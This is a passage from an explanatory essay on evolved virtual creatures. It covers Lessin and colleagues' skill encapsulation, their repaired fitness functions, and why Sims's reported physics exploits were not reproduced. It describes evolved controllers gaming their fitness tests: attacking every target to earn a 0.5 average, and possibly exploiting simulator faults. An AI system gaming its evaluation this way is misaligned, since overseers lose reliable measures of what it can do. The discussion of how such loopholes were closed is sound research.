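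where the half-brackets round down to a whole number. With bands of 0.5 metres per second and a maximum of 5, a creature that moves at 1.1 metres per second with an efficiency of 0.9 scores 0.29. One that moves at 1.4 with an efficiency of 0.2 scores 0.22, because it is in the same band and wastes more effort. One that moves at 1.6 with an efficiency of only 0.1 scores 0.31, because it has reached the next band.

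After each skill evolved, the program *encapsulated* it. It locked the skill's neurons against further mutation and added a multiplier to every signal that left them. A new control neuron set all these multipliers at once:

$$\text{signal out} = \sigma \times \text{original signal}, \qquad 0 \le \sigma \le 1$$

At $\sigma = 0$ the skill has no effect on the body, and at $\sigma = 1$ it works as it did when it evolved. Later circuits could therefore switch on "turn left" with a single signal, as if it were one muscle.

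Two skills may send conflicting signals to the same muscles. Lessin and colleagues handled this with *pandemonium*, an idea adapted from Oliver Selfridge's work in the 1950s. The designer pairs skills that shouldn't operate together, such as turning left and turning right. At any given moment, the program keeps the output of the more active skill and completely suppresses the other.

The creature Lessin and colleagues showed completed all ten tasks. It followed a moving target along a curved path, and it struck the ground by jumping straight up and landing, which gave jumping a use it didn't have in Sims's test. They estimated that the first five tasks roughly matched the earlier limit and the second five roughly doubled it.

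The doubling depends on how skills are counted. Only four of the ten (moving forward, turning left, turning right and striking) are distinct ways of moving, and the other six determine when the creature uses them. Counted by movements, the creature adds only striking to what a light follower can do. But a viewer could easily distinguish approach, attack and retreat, and Lessin and colleagues cared about what viewers would see because they wanted creatures as entertaining as real animals, so the claim is reasonable under their definition. They didn't report how many attempts the ten-skill creature took, so their result shows that such a repertoire can evolve, but not how reliably.

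### Human guidance and a one-reaction loophole

Lessin and colleagues guided evolution more closely than Sims, who chose a test and let a run proceed. They designed and ordered ten tests, decided which skills could draw on earlier ones and which should compete, and could pick a favourite among the high scorers after each stage. For the hardest tasks they also used *shaping*, which rewards partial progress before the full task. They compared this guidance to a syllabus for a human student, and argued that evolution still did what would be impractical by hand, such as placing muscles and designing movements.

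The drawback of locking in the early skills was that the creature's blocks and joints could no longer change once it could move forward. Later stages could add only muscles, light sensors and neurons. In Sims's runs, by contrast, a limb could still change shape while the creature was learning to steer. Lessin and colleagues suggested removing the locks after the final stage so that the parts could adapt to one another again.

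Lessin and colleagues had to repair some of the tests, including the one for turning away from a light. If the light is 10 degrees to the creature's left, the direct way to face away is to turn 170 degrees to the right. Turning 190 degrees to the left also works, but the creature faces the light on the way. The team added a penalty for starting in the wrong direction and tested more light positions near the creature's front.

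The last task had a more serious loophole. The harmless target was a single disc on the ground, and the dangerous one was a spinning stack of three. Early solutions evolved one fixed reaction for each position of the light and used it for both kinds of target. A creature that always attacked could do very well against the disc, fail against the stack, and still average 0.5. A creature that had begun to tell the targets apart but scored only 0.45 on each would have ranked below it.

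The researchers changed how the two results counted. For each direction, the program took the better and the worse of the two results. It averaged the better results over all $n$ directions to get $f_+$ and the worse ones to get $f_-$. The final fitness was

$$\frac{f_+ + 2n f_-}{2n + 1}$$

With four directions, the creature that always attacks has $f_+ = 1$ and $f_- = 0$, so it scores 1/9, or 0.11. The clumsy creature has 0.45 for both, so it scores 0.45. A creature that handles both targets perfectly in one direction and fails in the others scores 0.25, more than twice the attacker's score. The small weight on $f_+$ still lets a creature that can't yet do both tasks raise its score by getting better at one.

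The ordinary average had caused the same kind of problem with light followers that steered well from only some angles.

Reusing skills also gives some protection against exploits. A tower that fell over could score for moving forward, but it couldn't then follow a light around an arena. A simulator fault that a creature could trigger repeatedly would be harder to catch, because the creature might use the fault to steer and pass every later test.

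### Missing exploits and missing faults

Lessin and colleagues report no creature that gained speed by twitching or by knocking its corners together. Sims set explicit limits for each joint, whereas their joints mostly stopped when neighbouring parts ran into each other. Self-collision was therefore a normal part of movement, and some of the parts were boxes with corners. If PhysX had contained an error like the one Sims's jumpers exploited, ordinary walking might have triggered it.

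Both versions of Krčah's test would also have rewarded such an error, because a false impulse that throws a creature into the air raises its centre of gravity and its lowest block together. Lehman and colleagues describe his towers and somersaulting poles but mention no corner exploit among his jumpers.

These results don't contradict Sims's account, because neither project ran his faulty code. Even if a program did contain the fault and ten independent runs produced no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 26% per run, since

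$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

A hundred runs without one would lower that limit to about 3%. If the fault is absent, no number of runs would measure how easily Sims's creatures could have found it.

These projects are only part of the work that followed Sims. *Virtual Creature Morphology* (Lai, Leymarie and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for generating virtual bodies, describes his approach as still popular and mentions an annual competition for virtual creatures.

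To test the twitching report directly, researchers would have to reintroduce the fault. They could evolve some swimmers with the forward Euler method and a fixed step, evolve others from the same starting populations with an accurate method, and then test each group's winners in the other simulator. If the Euler swimmers twitched small parts and lost most of their speed under accurate physics, the experiment would have reproduced the exploit. The corner exploit is harder to test this way because nobody has published the code that caused it. Researchers could build a collision routine with a similar error and see whether jumpers evolved to exploit it, but success would show only that such an exploit can evolve, not that Sims's program had the same bug.
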